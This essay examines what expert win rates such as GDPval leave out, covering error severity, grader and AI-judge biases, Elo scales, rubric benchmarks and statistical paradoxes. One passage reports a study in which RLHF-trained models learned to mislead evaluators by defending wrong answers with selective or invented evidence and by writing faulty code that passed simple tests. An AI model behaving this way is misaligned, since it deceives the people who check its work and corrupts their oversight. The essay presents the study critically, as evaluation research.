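# What win rates against experts leave out: error severity, calibration and the decision to hand a task to AI

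## How a win rate against experts is measured

An organisation that needs a budget reconciled, referral letters written or a lease summarised can now often choose between an AI system and a person. Much of the evidence that AI companies publish on that choice comes from comparisons judged by experts. The experts look at two pieces of work, one by an AI and one by a human professional, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one. The AI's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins.

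Choosing the AI means delegating the task, which is to hand it to an AI system and put the output into use without a person redoing the work, whether or not someone reviews it first. A clinic delegates the drafting of its appointment letters when a system writes them and a receptionist glances over them before they go out. It is not delegation when a doctor writes the letter herself and asks a chatbot about one sentence. The deliverable is the finished thing the task calls for, such as a letter, a spreadsheet or a treatment plan.

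The expert baseline is the human work that an AI's work is compared with, such as the memo an experienced tax lawyer wrote in answer to the same request. If graders compare a hundred pairs of memos and prefer the AI's in 60 of them, the win rate is 60 percent. If they call another 14 pairs equal, the win-or-tie rate is 74 percent. Readers easily confuse the two numbers, and OpenAI gives the larger one in its product announcements.

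Neither number describes the mistakes in the work. That requires the worker's error profile, which covers how often the worker errs, how severely, in what way, how noticeably, and whether the errors recur together. Suppose two bookkeepers each mishandle five invoices in a hundred. One transposes digits, and the monthly bank reconciliation catches the mistakes. The other sends every payment for one supplier to the wrong account, and nobody notices until a letter arrives from the supplier's lawyer. A sensible employer would treat the two differently even though their error rates are the same.

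### GDPval, step by step

The best-known win rates across many professions come from GDPval, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for testing AI) that OpenAI released in September 2025. OpenAI presents it as the next step after exam-style question sets and tests of software repair. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the benchmark.

GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations that earn the most in total wages and are mainly digital. They counted an occupation as digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were done on a computer. An OpenAI model classified the tasks as digital or not. The 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year and include compliance officers,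 social workers, film editors and real estate brokers.

The team then recruited professionals with at least four years in their occupation and an average of 14. Candidates had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Each task the experts supplied consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced in response. In one public task, the AI acts as the sound technician for a touring band of five. The band's management wants a one-page stage plot as a PDF, with icons for every amplifier, microphone and monitor and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The request includes many details. For example, the drummer sings but wears no in-ear monitor, and so needs a loudspeaker on the floor at about the ten o'clock position.

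Professionals need about seven hours on average to complete a task, and the longest tasks take several weeks. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times, and its author revised it between reviews. The full set holds 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each occupation, and the paper's headline scores are based on these 220.

Each model attempted every public task three times, and three graders from the relevant occupation assessed each attempt. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a grader sees only the task and two unlabelled deliverables, and ranks them. Nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model could take about two thousand hours of professional time if graders judged every pair separately. That time allows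 for careful reading, but graders of the same work agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, and they could sometimes recognize a model's work by its style.

This design compares the AI's work with that of an experienced, carefully screened professional on a task from the professional's own field. A clinic or law firm deciding whether to assign a job to AI might otherwise give it to a trainee or to a good but tired employee. The AI's win rate against that person could be higher than the published one, because the person is less experienced or less alert than the professional in the study, or lower, because an employee knows the client and the house rules and can ask colleagues questions.

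Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. They also wrote all the necessary context into each request, and real requests are seldom so complete. In a side experiment, they cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length, removing hints such as where in the files to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, did worse on the short versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Specifying a task is sometimes most of the work, and the published win rates apply to a manager who has already done it.

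### The scores so far

In the first round, in September 2025, graders compared seven models with the experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6 percent of its deliverables rated as good as the expert's or better. OpenAI's models had improved at a roughly steady pace, from a win rate of 12.5 percent for GPT-4o to 39.0 percent for GPT-5. The strongest models nearly matched experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, but in some other sectors every model scored low. Models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and their results fell steadily as tasks grew longer.

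Patwardhan and colleagues add that models equalled or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which seems inconsistent with 47.6 percent. A share of tasks and a share of comparisons are different measures, but they do not reconcile the two figures. The result also depends on how ties are counted. Suppose two workers are equally good and graders call 14 percent of their comparisons a draw. Each then wins 43 percent and has a win-or-tie rate of 57 percent. Parity on the combined measure is therefore 50 percent plus half the share of ties, so a model with a win-or-tie rate of 52 percent may still lose more often than it wins.

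By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74 percent of comparisons with experts (60 percent wins and 14 percent ties), so graders preferred the human's work in only about a quarter of them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published that April, reports a combined rate of wins and ties of 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 83.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.3 percent. The announcement gives only the combined figure, so readers cannot tell how many of GPT-5.5's successes were outright wins.

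The order of the top models on that list means little. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells for harder work that needs higher accuracy, scored 82.3 percent, lower than the ordinary GPT-5.5. If comparisons on the same task tend to come out the same way, 220 tasks give a standard error of a little over two percentage points for scores this high, so gaps of two or three points between models could easily be chance. The rise from 47.6 to 84.9 percent in seven months is too large to be easily explained by chance.

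Later in the year OpenAI gave the measure less prominence. The results tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its next flagship model, have no row for GDPval. They list other tests of professional work instead, including a test of automating tasks across business software, on which the new model scored 41.4 percent.

### Why evaluators compare

Expert comparison suits tasks with many acceptable answers. A computer can check the answer to an arithmetic question, but nobody can write an answer key that covers every acceptable stage plot, sales presentation or care plan. Patwardhan and colleagues say they used head-to-head judgments by experts because such work is difficult to grade automatically. Their graders considered correctness as well as structure, style, format and relevance, which clients also pay for. Professionals can draw on their experience to compare two deliverables without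 first turning their judgment into a list of rules.

A win rate also compares the model directly with the people who would otherwise do the work. A manager who learns that a model scored 70 out of 100 on an accounting test has to guess what an accountant would have scored, but doesn't have to guess if the result is a win rate of 70 percent against accountants. This is an advantage when deciding who should do the work, and many benchmarks lack it.

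Patwardhan and colleagues also argue that the measure has no upper limit. Scores on an ordinary test bunch up near 100 percent and stop separating good models from better ones, but in a comparison the evaluators can always bring in a stronger opponent. The argument is sound, but a win rate against a fixed set of human deliverables does have a ceiling, and a model at 84.9 percent has little room left to rise. To lift that ceiling, they suggest replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models. The win rate would then still separate models from one another, but it would no longer compare them with human experts, which is the comparison that bears directly on delegation.

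### Ratings without a human in them

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently of their makers, runs GDPval-AA on the 220 public GDPval tasks. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model first works through the tasks alone, with tools for searching the web, viewing images and running code. An AI judge, drawn from a panel of three leading models, then ranks two models' submissions for the same task without being told which model produced which. No human professionals produce or grade the submissions.

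From many thousands of such verdicts the firm computes an Elo rating for each model, a type of score that chess federations use to rank players. On the conventional Elo scale, the chance that judges prefer model A to model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. When they are equal, A has a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises that chance to 64 percent, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 91 percent. A computer estimates the ratings by maximum likelihood, which means it searches for the ratings that would make the observed wins and losses most probable.

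Since autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis has used a variant called the Crowd-BT model to allow for judges' mistakes. In its standard form, this model assigns the judge a quality, η, between 0 and 1. The judge then picks A with probability ηP + (1 − η)(1 − P), where P is the chance from the formula above. If A is the better work in 80 percent of cases and the judge reads the pair correctly 90 percent of the time, A will win 74 percent of the verdicts (0.9 × 0.8 plus 0.1 × 0.2). The model is used to estimate the 80 percent from the 74 percent.

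The formula uses only the gaps between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would change none of the predictions. Evaluators therefore have to fix the scale by assigning one competitor a number. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the second version of GDPval-AA in June, it set human expert performance at 1000. On that scale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was rated 1818 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1531. Three months later, the firm changed the anchor to an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which it now sets at 1600, and it fits every other rating relative to that.

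For a few months, readers could see where human experts ranked on the Elo scale, but a model's Elo lead over them is a poor substitute for having human experts judge the work. By the Elo formula, GPT-5.5's 531-point lead over the experts implies that judges would prefer its work about 95 percent of the time. OpenAI reported 84.9 percent for the same model, with ties included. The two evaluations gave the model different tools and used different judges, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

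The current ratings in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* don't show how models compare with humans. The benchmark lists Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 1856. The three are practically level, since each rating has a margin of about 26 points either way and a ten-point lead corresponds to winning 51 comparisons in a hundred. A clinic manager can learn from this list which models judges tend to prefer, but not whether any of them does the clinic's work as well as its staff. The list also wouldn't reveal a fault that all the models shared. If every model left the same warning out of a discharge letter, the omission would cancel out in each comparison and the ratings wouldn't change.

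Scores also change for reasons unrelated to a model's quality. In the week before the June change, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 1932 for Claude Fable 5 on the older version of the scale, 114 points above its score on the new one. A model's settings and the way it works through a task also affect its score. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, enough for judges to prefer the older model's work in about 56% of comparisons. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor and 60 for two of Anthropic's models.

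### Fixing a standard in advance

Other researchers have tried to measure whether the work is good enough, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. The index also compares AI work with human work, but by a stricter standard. Its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development and video production. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. At publication the best system, an AI agent called Manus, met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects.

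The best GDPval result was 47.6 percent only a month earlier. Much of that gap comes from the projects themselves, which were longer and far more visual than a typical GDPval task and required work such as 3D models and animations that the systems of 2025 handled badly. The scoring rule doesn't explain the whole gap, but it does shift attention to whether the files open and whether the job is complete, because the evaluator has to imagine a paying client. Under that rule, polish in one part of the work cannot make up for a missing part.

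APEX-Agents, which the recruiting and data company Mercor released in January 2026, grades AI work against a rubric instead of comparing it with a human deliverable. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote 480 tasks, each with its own rubric listing checkable statements about what a correct deliverable contains. One criterion might require a valuation to arrive at a particular figure. An attempt passes only if it satisfies every criterion. The leading model at release, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24 percent of the tasks on a single attempt. Artificial Analysis now runs its own version, which tests agents on long tasks that span several applications.

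Rubric scores look low beside win rates partly because a model must meet every criterion to pass a task. GDP.pdf, Surge AI's test of reasoning over long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra satisfied every criterion on 31 percent of attempts, against 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model had a 91 percent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would meet all 13 only 29 percent of the time. A model can therefore get nearly everything right and still fail most tasks. Whether that should worry a buyer depends on which criteria it misses, since an unmet criterion may be a wrong total in a contract or a missing page number.

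Rubric writers can list only the faults they foresee, so an attempt may satisfy every criterion and still contain an invented fact in a paragraph that no criterion covers. An expert comparing two deliverables might notice the invented fact. A pass rate of 31 percent also can't be compared with human performance unless the evaluators give professionals the same test, and the professionals might score poorly too.

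AA-Briefcase, launched in June 2026, sets tasks within simulated business projects that last several weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026) scores the work with both rubric checks and pairwise judgments of analysis and presentation. To combine the two in one rating, the firm creates artificial matches in which the model with the better rubric results wins, and converts these into Elo points too. The headline rating therefore rewards getting the facts right, but it is still relative, with one setting of GPT-5.5 fixed at 1000. A buyer who wants to know how many checks a model failed needs the rubric pass rate.

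## What sways an expert grader's choice

Experts needed about seven hours to produce a GDPval deliverable, but Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a given task. In that time, a grader can read two documents closely and check some of their contents against the reference files, but can't rebuild the spreadsheet or read everything the author read.

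Graders can quickly spot some faults, such as a file that won't open or slide text that runs off the edge. A missing section is nearly as easy to catch, because the request lists what the deliverable should contain. A wrong source figure is harder to catch because it looks like a right one. If a lease summary gives the annual rent as $84,000, the grader has to open the lease to learn that it is $48,000. If two summaries disagree about the rent, the grader knows to check it. But if both leave out the deadline for giving notice, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

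*GDP.pdf* (2026), the paper on Surge AI's benchmark, describes how an answer can list nearly the same companies as the correct one and still be completely wrong, because it includes the one company that a footnote disqualifies. It also reports that the best models gave confident wrong answers unexpectedly often when an amendment overrode an earlier line. A grader who has not read the footnote or the amendment will not notice these errors.

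### The reasons graders wrote down

GDPval's graders explained their choices in writing. Patwardhan and colleagues had an AI model sort the explanations by type of fault, and they report each fault as a percentage of all the samples from a given model.

| Fault named by graders | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.68 | 2.22 | 3.43 | 3.18 |
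| Requested deliverable missing | 1.77 | 1.36 | 7.78 | 6.01 |
| Required content missing | 3.79 | 5.40 | 8.23 | 8.23 |
| Required visuals missing | 2.42 | 2.47 | 3.23 | 3.43 |
| Wrong format | 0.56 | 0.81 | 4.19 | 4.90 |
| Unusable files | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.36 | 0.86 |
| Broken formatting | 2.58 | 5.05 | 4.65 | 8.18 |

The four models' win rates differed widely, but their recorded factual error rates were all between 2.2 and 3.4 percent. The models differed much more on faults that a grader can see at a glance. Gemini failed to supply a requested deliverable almost six times as often as GPT-5, and Grok's output had broken formatting three times as often as Claude's.

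Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the expert in 47.6 percent of comparisons, against about 39 percent for GPT-5. Graders named slightly more factual errors in Claude's work (53 cases against 44, out of 1,980 comparisons), but that difference could easily be chance. They apparently found the two models about equally accurate and preferred Claude for other reasons. One reason was substantive, since GPT-5 left out required content more often, but the largest gap between the two models in the table is in broken formatting.

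These figures count only the errors that graders noticed and named. In the first version of the analysis, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each sample at most one label, so a deliverable that was both ugly and wrong might count only as ugly. They left the label blank when the grader's reason was unclear. Claude's seven percentages add up to about 15, yet it lost 52 percent of its comparisons, which leaves most of its losses unexplained. The results also seem to depend on how the researchers sorted the errors. The first version of the paper lists Grok among the models with the fewest accuracy errors, while the later table puts it second highest. The 2 to 3 percent is therefore closer to a lower bound on factual error than to an estimate of it.

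### Layout and file type

*OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (The Decoder, 2025) suggests that layout and visual design influence the graders, and that models lose this advantage in plain text. In the figures it takes from GDPval's chart, Claude got the best results on PDFs, slides and spreadsheets, and GPT-5 on plain text. Claude's win rate was 14 percent on plain text, but 46 percent on PDFs, 45 percent on Excel files and 48 percent on PowerPoint files. GPT-5's was 22 percent on plain text and 36 percent on Excel files.

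That is plausible, but Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to differ in occupation and kind of work as well as format. Claude also ran in Anthropic's own app, which had an upgraded feature for creating files, so some of its lead may come from better tools.

In a second experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues kept the tasks the same but gave GPT-5 a long prompt, mostly about formatting. They instructed the model to convert every page or slide to an image, check for cut-off or overlapping text, and avoid a type of hyphen that displays badly on some computers. The black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Formatting may not account for the whole gain, because the prompt also asked the model to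 check its work against the instructions, and the researchers had GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. Still, the result suggests that a developer can raise a win rate noticeably without making the figures in the work more reliable.

### How much one vote is worth

To measure how far graders agree, Patwardhan and colleagues score each vote as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂,

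agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

The average is 70.8 percent. Two graders who guessed at random, calling 14 percent of pairs a tie, would score about 51 percent.

If one deliverable in every pair really is better, and each grader independently picks it with probability q, two graders agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This comes to 71 percent when q is about 0.82. A single vote would then be wrong more than one time in six, and a majority of three graders about one time in twelve. When other experts re-examined the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's, they judged the model's work to be better in 23 percent of their ratings.

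Random mistakes like these matter little in an average over 1,980 votes, though they pull a win rate towards 50 percent. Shared habits are a bigger problem because averaging does not remove them. If every grader takes a clean layout as a sign of careful work, they will agree with one another and misjudge the same documents.

OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 65.7 percent of the time, about five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. The grader runs on GPT-5, and it agreed with the experts less often when grading the stronger OpenAI models. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) tried three other AI judges on GDPval tasks and found that they agreed with one another 72 to 77 percent of the time. One of these judges matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, but with so small a sample, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere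 from about 55 to 85 percent.

### Confidence, length and citations

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate AI answers for overall quality and another group to mark specific errors in the same answers. They estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Like the other early experiments on what people reward in AI answers, this one did not use senior professionals as judges.

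Hosking and colleagues also had models write in an assertive or a cautious tone, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, though good answers may simply sound more confident.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the effects of training a model on human judgments of its answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people approve of or are predicted to approve of. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After the training, their approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41 percent of wrong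 answers before the training and 65 percent after it. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

Those models were small, and GDPval's graders have more time and know the field. But the same incentive applies to any developer who trains on graders' preferences, because work that looks better without being better can also raise a win rate.

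Later studies suggest that experts are somewhat less swayed by irrelevant citations and length than ordinary users are. In *Search Arena* (2025), ordinary users compared AI answers that cited sources. Citations that supported a claim made an answer more popular, with a coefficient of 0.29 in the statistical model, but irrelevant citations did almost as much (0.27). In *SciArena* (2025), researchers judged answers about scientific literature and preferred citations that supported the text. Length also influenced them less, with a coefficient of 0.141, against 0.33 in *Search Arena*.

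*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, judged by 102 researchers. Once the analysis accounted for differences in content, length had no significant effect, and more citations slightly reduced an answer's chance of winning. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports the opposite for literature reviews, where the number of citations had an "almost decisive" effect on votes. Hou and colleagues' analysis is better evidence because it separates the effect of citations from the effects of length and content.

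Subject knowledge also mattered in a very small fact-check in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). Of 12 responses that made factual claims, 9 contained an error, and users twice chose the option with the most errors. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something.

None of these studies planted a serious error in a polished professional deliverable to see whether experts would still prefer it. The results make it likely that experts are harder to sway than the public, but they don't show how often experts prefer a polished document that contains a serious error.

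### When the judge is an AI

AI judges now produce many published rankings, including Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, and several of their biases are stronger than people's. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), AI judges chose the flattering version of an answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The AI judges also chose answers with jargon or vague statements more often than people did. Hou and colleagues found that two of their four AI judges, Gemma and Qwen, strongly favoured longer answers to scientific questions, although length had not swayed researchers on the same questions. Instructing the judges to avoid this bias changed at most 3 percent of their decisions.

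Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether comparing answers makes AI judges easier to distract. They took the answer that a judge had rejected, rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. When the judge compared two answers, its preference flipped in about 35 percent of cases. When it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the preference implied by the scores flipped in only 9 percent. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of comparisons, but gave identical scores 85 to 93 percent of the time when scoring the answers separately. The judges were open models from 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

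Separate scores can also mislead, because a serious error may barely lower them. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) planted one error at a time in a data-science report and had seven recent models mark each version against a 26-item rubric. The original averaged 95 percent, and a copy with a wrong headline result averaged 92. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both versions 82. A wrong main finding affects only a few of the 26 items, so even a grader who spots it may take off little. A copy with invented data averaged 14 percent because the rubric gives such work zero overall, though Claude Haiku 4.5 still gave it full marks. Alexander also found that models marked their own work about 9 points higher than other models did.

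### The case for comparing anyway

Defenders of win rates can cite good evidence that people are better at choosing between two things than at scoring one. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes an experiment in which attorneys judged answers of several quality levels. Their pairwise choices recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging paintings agreed more closely on all five dimensions of quality when they compared works than when they rated them.

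AI judges also become more consistent. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), four of them compared 12 AI systems with a fixed baseline and barely disagreed about which answer was better. However, the order of the answers biased their choices by 1.23 times the typical difference the evaluation was meant to detect. Evaluators can cancel this bias by showing each pair in both orders, but that won't remove a judge's preference for confident prose, which doesn't depend on order.

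The legal experiment gives the strongest of these results because it tests judgments against a known order of quality rather than only measuring agreement. It supports using comparisons to decide which of two pieces of work is better overall, but a buyer who needs to know whether the better one contains a dangerous mistake has to ask that separately.

Presentation is part of professional quality, so graders are right to give it some weight. A client who can't read a chart has not received what they paid for, and a badly organised handover note can cause mistakes. But the recipient can usually see bad formatting and fix it or send the work back, whereas a wrong figure may go straight into a contract or a patient's record. A single vote doesn't separate these two kinds of fault. Tidy presentation may also be a weaker sign of care in AI work than in human work, because a model can produce a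 tidy document whether or not it has checked the contents.

Graders can judge accuracy separately from presentation. *DUET* (2026) instructs them to put factual accuracy first and presentation last, and to give a low score to a well-formatted answer whose central figure is wrong. Artificial Analysis collects separate results for rubric checks, analysis and presentation in AA-Briefcase, so a buyer can compare them to tell whether a model leads because its conclusions are right or because its slides are neater.

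## What a win rate leaves out, in numbers

When a grader picks the AI's lease summary over the lawyer's, the vote shows which summary the grader thought was better, but not by how much. The AI gets one vote whether it won because its headings were clearer or because the lawyer misread the rent.

Let a be the value of the AI's output on a task and h the value of the human's, measured by what the client gains or loses from using the work. Leaving ties aside, the win rate is the probability that the AI's output is the better one:

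win rate = P(a > h)

An organisation that will hand over hundreds of tasks also needs the average difference in value, where E stands for the average over all tasks:

mean difference = E[a − h]

The win rate uses only the sign of a − h, while the mean difference also uses its size, so the two can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose System A beats the human by 1 unit (say, $100 of the client's money) on 80 percent of tasks and loses by 10 units on the other 20 percent. System B wins by 1 unit on only 45 percent of tasks but loses by half a unit on the other 55 percent.

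System A: 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 10 = −1.2

System B: 0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 0.5 = +0.175

System A's win rate is 35 points higher than System B's, but over a hundred tasks it leaves the client 120 units worse off than the human would have, while System B leaves the client 17.5 units better off. Neither figure includes savings in wages.

The same arithmetic gives a break-even rule. The AI's work is better on average when

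average loss / average win < share of wins / share of losses

For System A the right-hand side is 4, but its losses are ten times as large as its wins. For System B it is only 0.82, which is enough because its losses are half the size of its wins. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 percent of its GDPval comparisons and lost 26 percent, so its work was better on average only if its typical loss was less than 2.3 times the size of its typical win, which nobody can check from the votes.

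### The same work, a different score

A winning deliverable can contain a severe error. Suppose a doctor's discharge letter doubles the dose of a heart drug, and the AI's letter leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. A careful grader may judge the doctor's letter more dangerous, in which case the AI wins with a letter that could still put the patient back in hospital. The AI can also win if the grader misses the omission.

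A win rate also depends on which expert the system is compared with. Suppose a steady system produces work worth 70 points on every task, and an uneven one produces work worth 80 on half the tasks and 50 on the rest. Against an expert whose work is always worth 75, the steady system never wins and the uneven one wins half the time. Against an expert whose work is always worth 65, the steady system always wins and the uneven one still wins half the time. Changing the expert reverses the systems' ranking by win rate, but their average scores remain 70 and 65.

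Preferences between systems can even be circular. Suppose three systems, P, Q and R, each do the same three tasks. On the first task P does best, then Q, then R. On the second the order is R, P, Q, and on the third it is Q, R, P. P beats Q on two of the three tasks, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two, so none of them is the best by win rate.

Comparisons between random draws can also form circles. The best-known example is a set of four dice that Bradley Efron invented and Martin Gardner popularized in his Mathematical Games column in 1970, according to *Intransitive Dice* (2013).

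| Die | Faces | Average roll | Beats, two times in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.67 | Second |
| Second | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | Third |
| Third | 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 | 3.33 | Fourth |
| Fourth | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.00 | First |

The first die beats the second two times in three despite having the lowest average of the four, because it wins by only one and loses by three.

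Circles also occur in real evaluations. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that AI judges sometimes prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. This is partly due to the order in which a judge sees the answers and partly due to inconsistent reasoning. Adding up the verdicts also produced circles between whole models, so a model's rank could depend on which model served as the baseline. An Elo table can't show such a circle, because it gives each model a single number.

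### How bad GPT-5's losses were

Patwardhan and colleagues made one check on severity, in which experts re-examined GPT-5's losing deliverables and sorted them into four categories. The shares for "bad" and "acceptable but subpar" in this table come from subtracting the rounded figures the researchers report.

| Rating | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong if used, such as a wrong diagnosis, advice to commit fraud or an insult to a customer | about 3% |
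| Bad | Unfit for use, but not dangerous or offensive | about 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the human's work was stronger | about 48% |
| Model better | The rater disagreed with the original grader | about 23% |

About 71 percent of the ratings therefore went to work that a client could have used. This supports the win rate as a measure, since it suggests that most of GPT-5's losses were mild. GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of its comparisons, and experts rated 3 percent of those losses catastrophic, which is about 1.8 percent of all its deliverables, or one in 55. This figure assumes that none of its winning deliverables was catastrophic, but the experts did not rate those.

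They also did not rate the human deliverables, so we don't know the error profile of either side. GPT-5's catastrophic rating rate of one in 55 would be an argument for delegation if the professionals' own work would have earned that rating one time in 30, but a strong argument against it if the professionals' rate were one in 500. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that a related calculation does not account for the possibility that the human's work is also unacceptable.

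The severity categories are also rough. The most severe one includes both insulting a customer and giving advice that could physically injure someone. The examples of "bad" answers are rambling, irrelevant or incoherent, so a tidy budget with a wrong total fits neither category well. The later version of the paper keeps the severity figures but corrects "just over half the tasks" to "just under half".

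These proportions may not apply to newer models. GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1 percent of its comparisons, and if 3 percent of those losses were catastrophic, the catastrophic rate across all comparisons would be about one in 220. But missing sections and broken slides may be easier for developers to fix than rare dangerous mistakes, in which case a larger share of the remaining losses would be severe.

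Patwardhan and colleagues also use the win rate to estimate how much money AI could save. In one scenario an expert reviews the model's output and redoes the task if the output isn't good enough. With w for the win rate, the expected cost per task is

model cost + review cost + (1 − w) × cost of the human doing the task

For GPT-5, the expected cost per task is about $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or $307, compared with $361 for the human alone. The formula treats the win rate as the chance that the output is good enough to use, and it assumes that accepted work causes no further costs. Patwardhan and colleagues say the analysis leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which can be "disproportionately expensive" in some fields. The saving is $54 per task, so one unnoticed $5,400 error in every hundred tasks would cancel it.

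### Hand's paradox

Medical statisticians have long argued about a measure closely related to the win rate, the probability that a randomly chosen patient on a new treatment does better than a randomly chosen patient on the old one. They call it the probability of superiority or the probabilistic index, among other names. *Probabilistic index* argues for the measure on the grounds that a clinician may not know what to make of an improvement of half a standard deviation, but can easily grasp the chance that one patient does better than another. Win rates against experts have much the same advantage.

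The number is easy to misread as the share of patients the treatment helps. *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine* (Greenland, Fay and colleagues, 2020) corrects an article that made this mistake about a weight-loss drug. Patients on the drug ended up one pound lighter on average than patients on placebo, and a random patient on the drug had a 48.6 percent chance of being heavier than a random patient on placebo. The article concluded that 48.6 percent of patients got worse, but the drug could have made every patient exactly one pound lighter. The figure is close to half only because people's weights differ by much more than a pound.

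The two readings can even lead to opposite conclusions, a result known as Hand's paradox after the statistician David Hand. Eckles (2023), in *confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority*, repeats Hand's example, in which higher scores are better. Without treatment, three patients would score 5, 1 and 3. With treatment, the same patients would score 0, 2 and 4. The treatment helps two of the three, a win rate of 67 percent. But a random treated score is higher than a random untreated score in only three of the nine possible pairings, a win rate of 33 percent.

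Greenland and colleagues report that even if scores follow ordinary bell curves with equal spread, the paradox is possible whenever the chance for random pairs lies between 17 and 83 percent. According to *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026), the two measures are guaranteed to agree only under strong assumptions, such as that the treatment changes every patient's outcome by the same amount.

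Even and Josse (2025), in *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, suggest comparing each treated patient with the most similar untreated patient. In one of their examples, a treatment helps a majority of patients and harms a minority who would have had the best outcomes without it. If the minority is 40 percent, matching similar patients gives the treatment a 60 percent win rate, while comparing random pairs gives it 36 percent. When they reanalysed CRASH-3, a brain injury drug trial with over 12,000 patients, they found a significant effect with their method but not with the usual comparison.

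GDPval avoids this confusion because the AI and the human do the same task. Two workers can summarise the same lease, whereas a patient can't be both treated and untreated. Eckles agrees, in the discussion below the post, that this pairing removes many of the problems of interpretation. The problems return if a clinic compares AI letters about some patients with doctors' letters about others.

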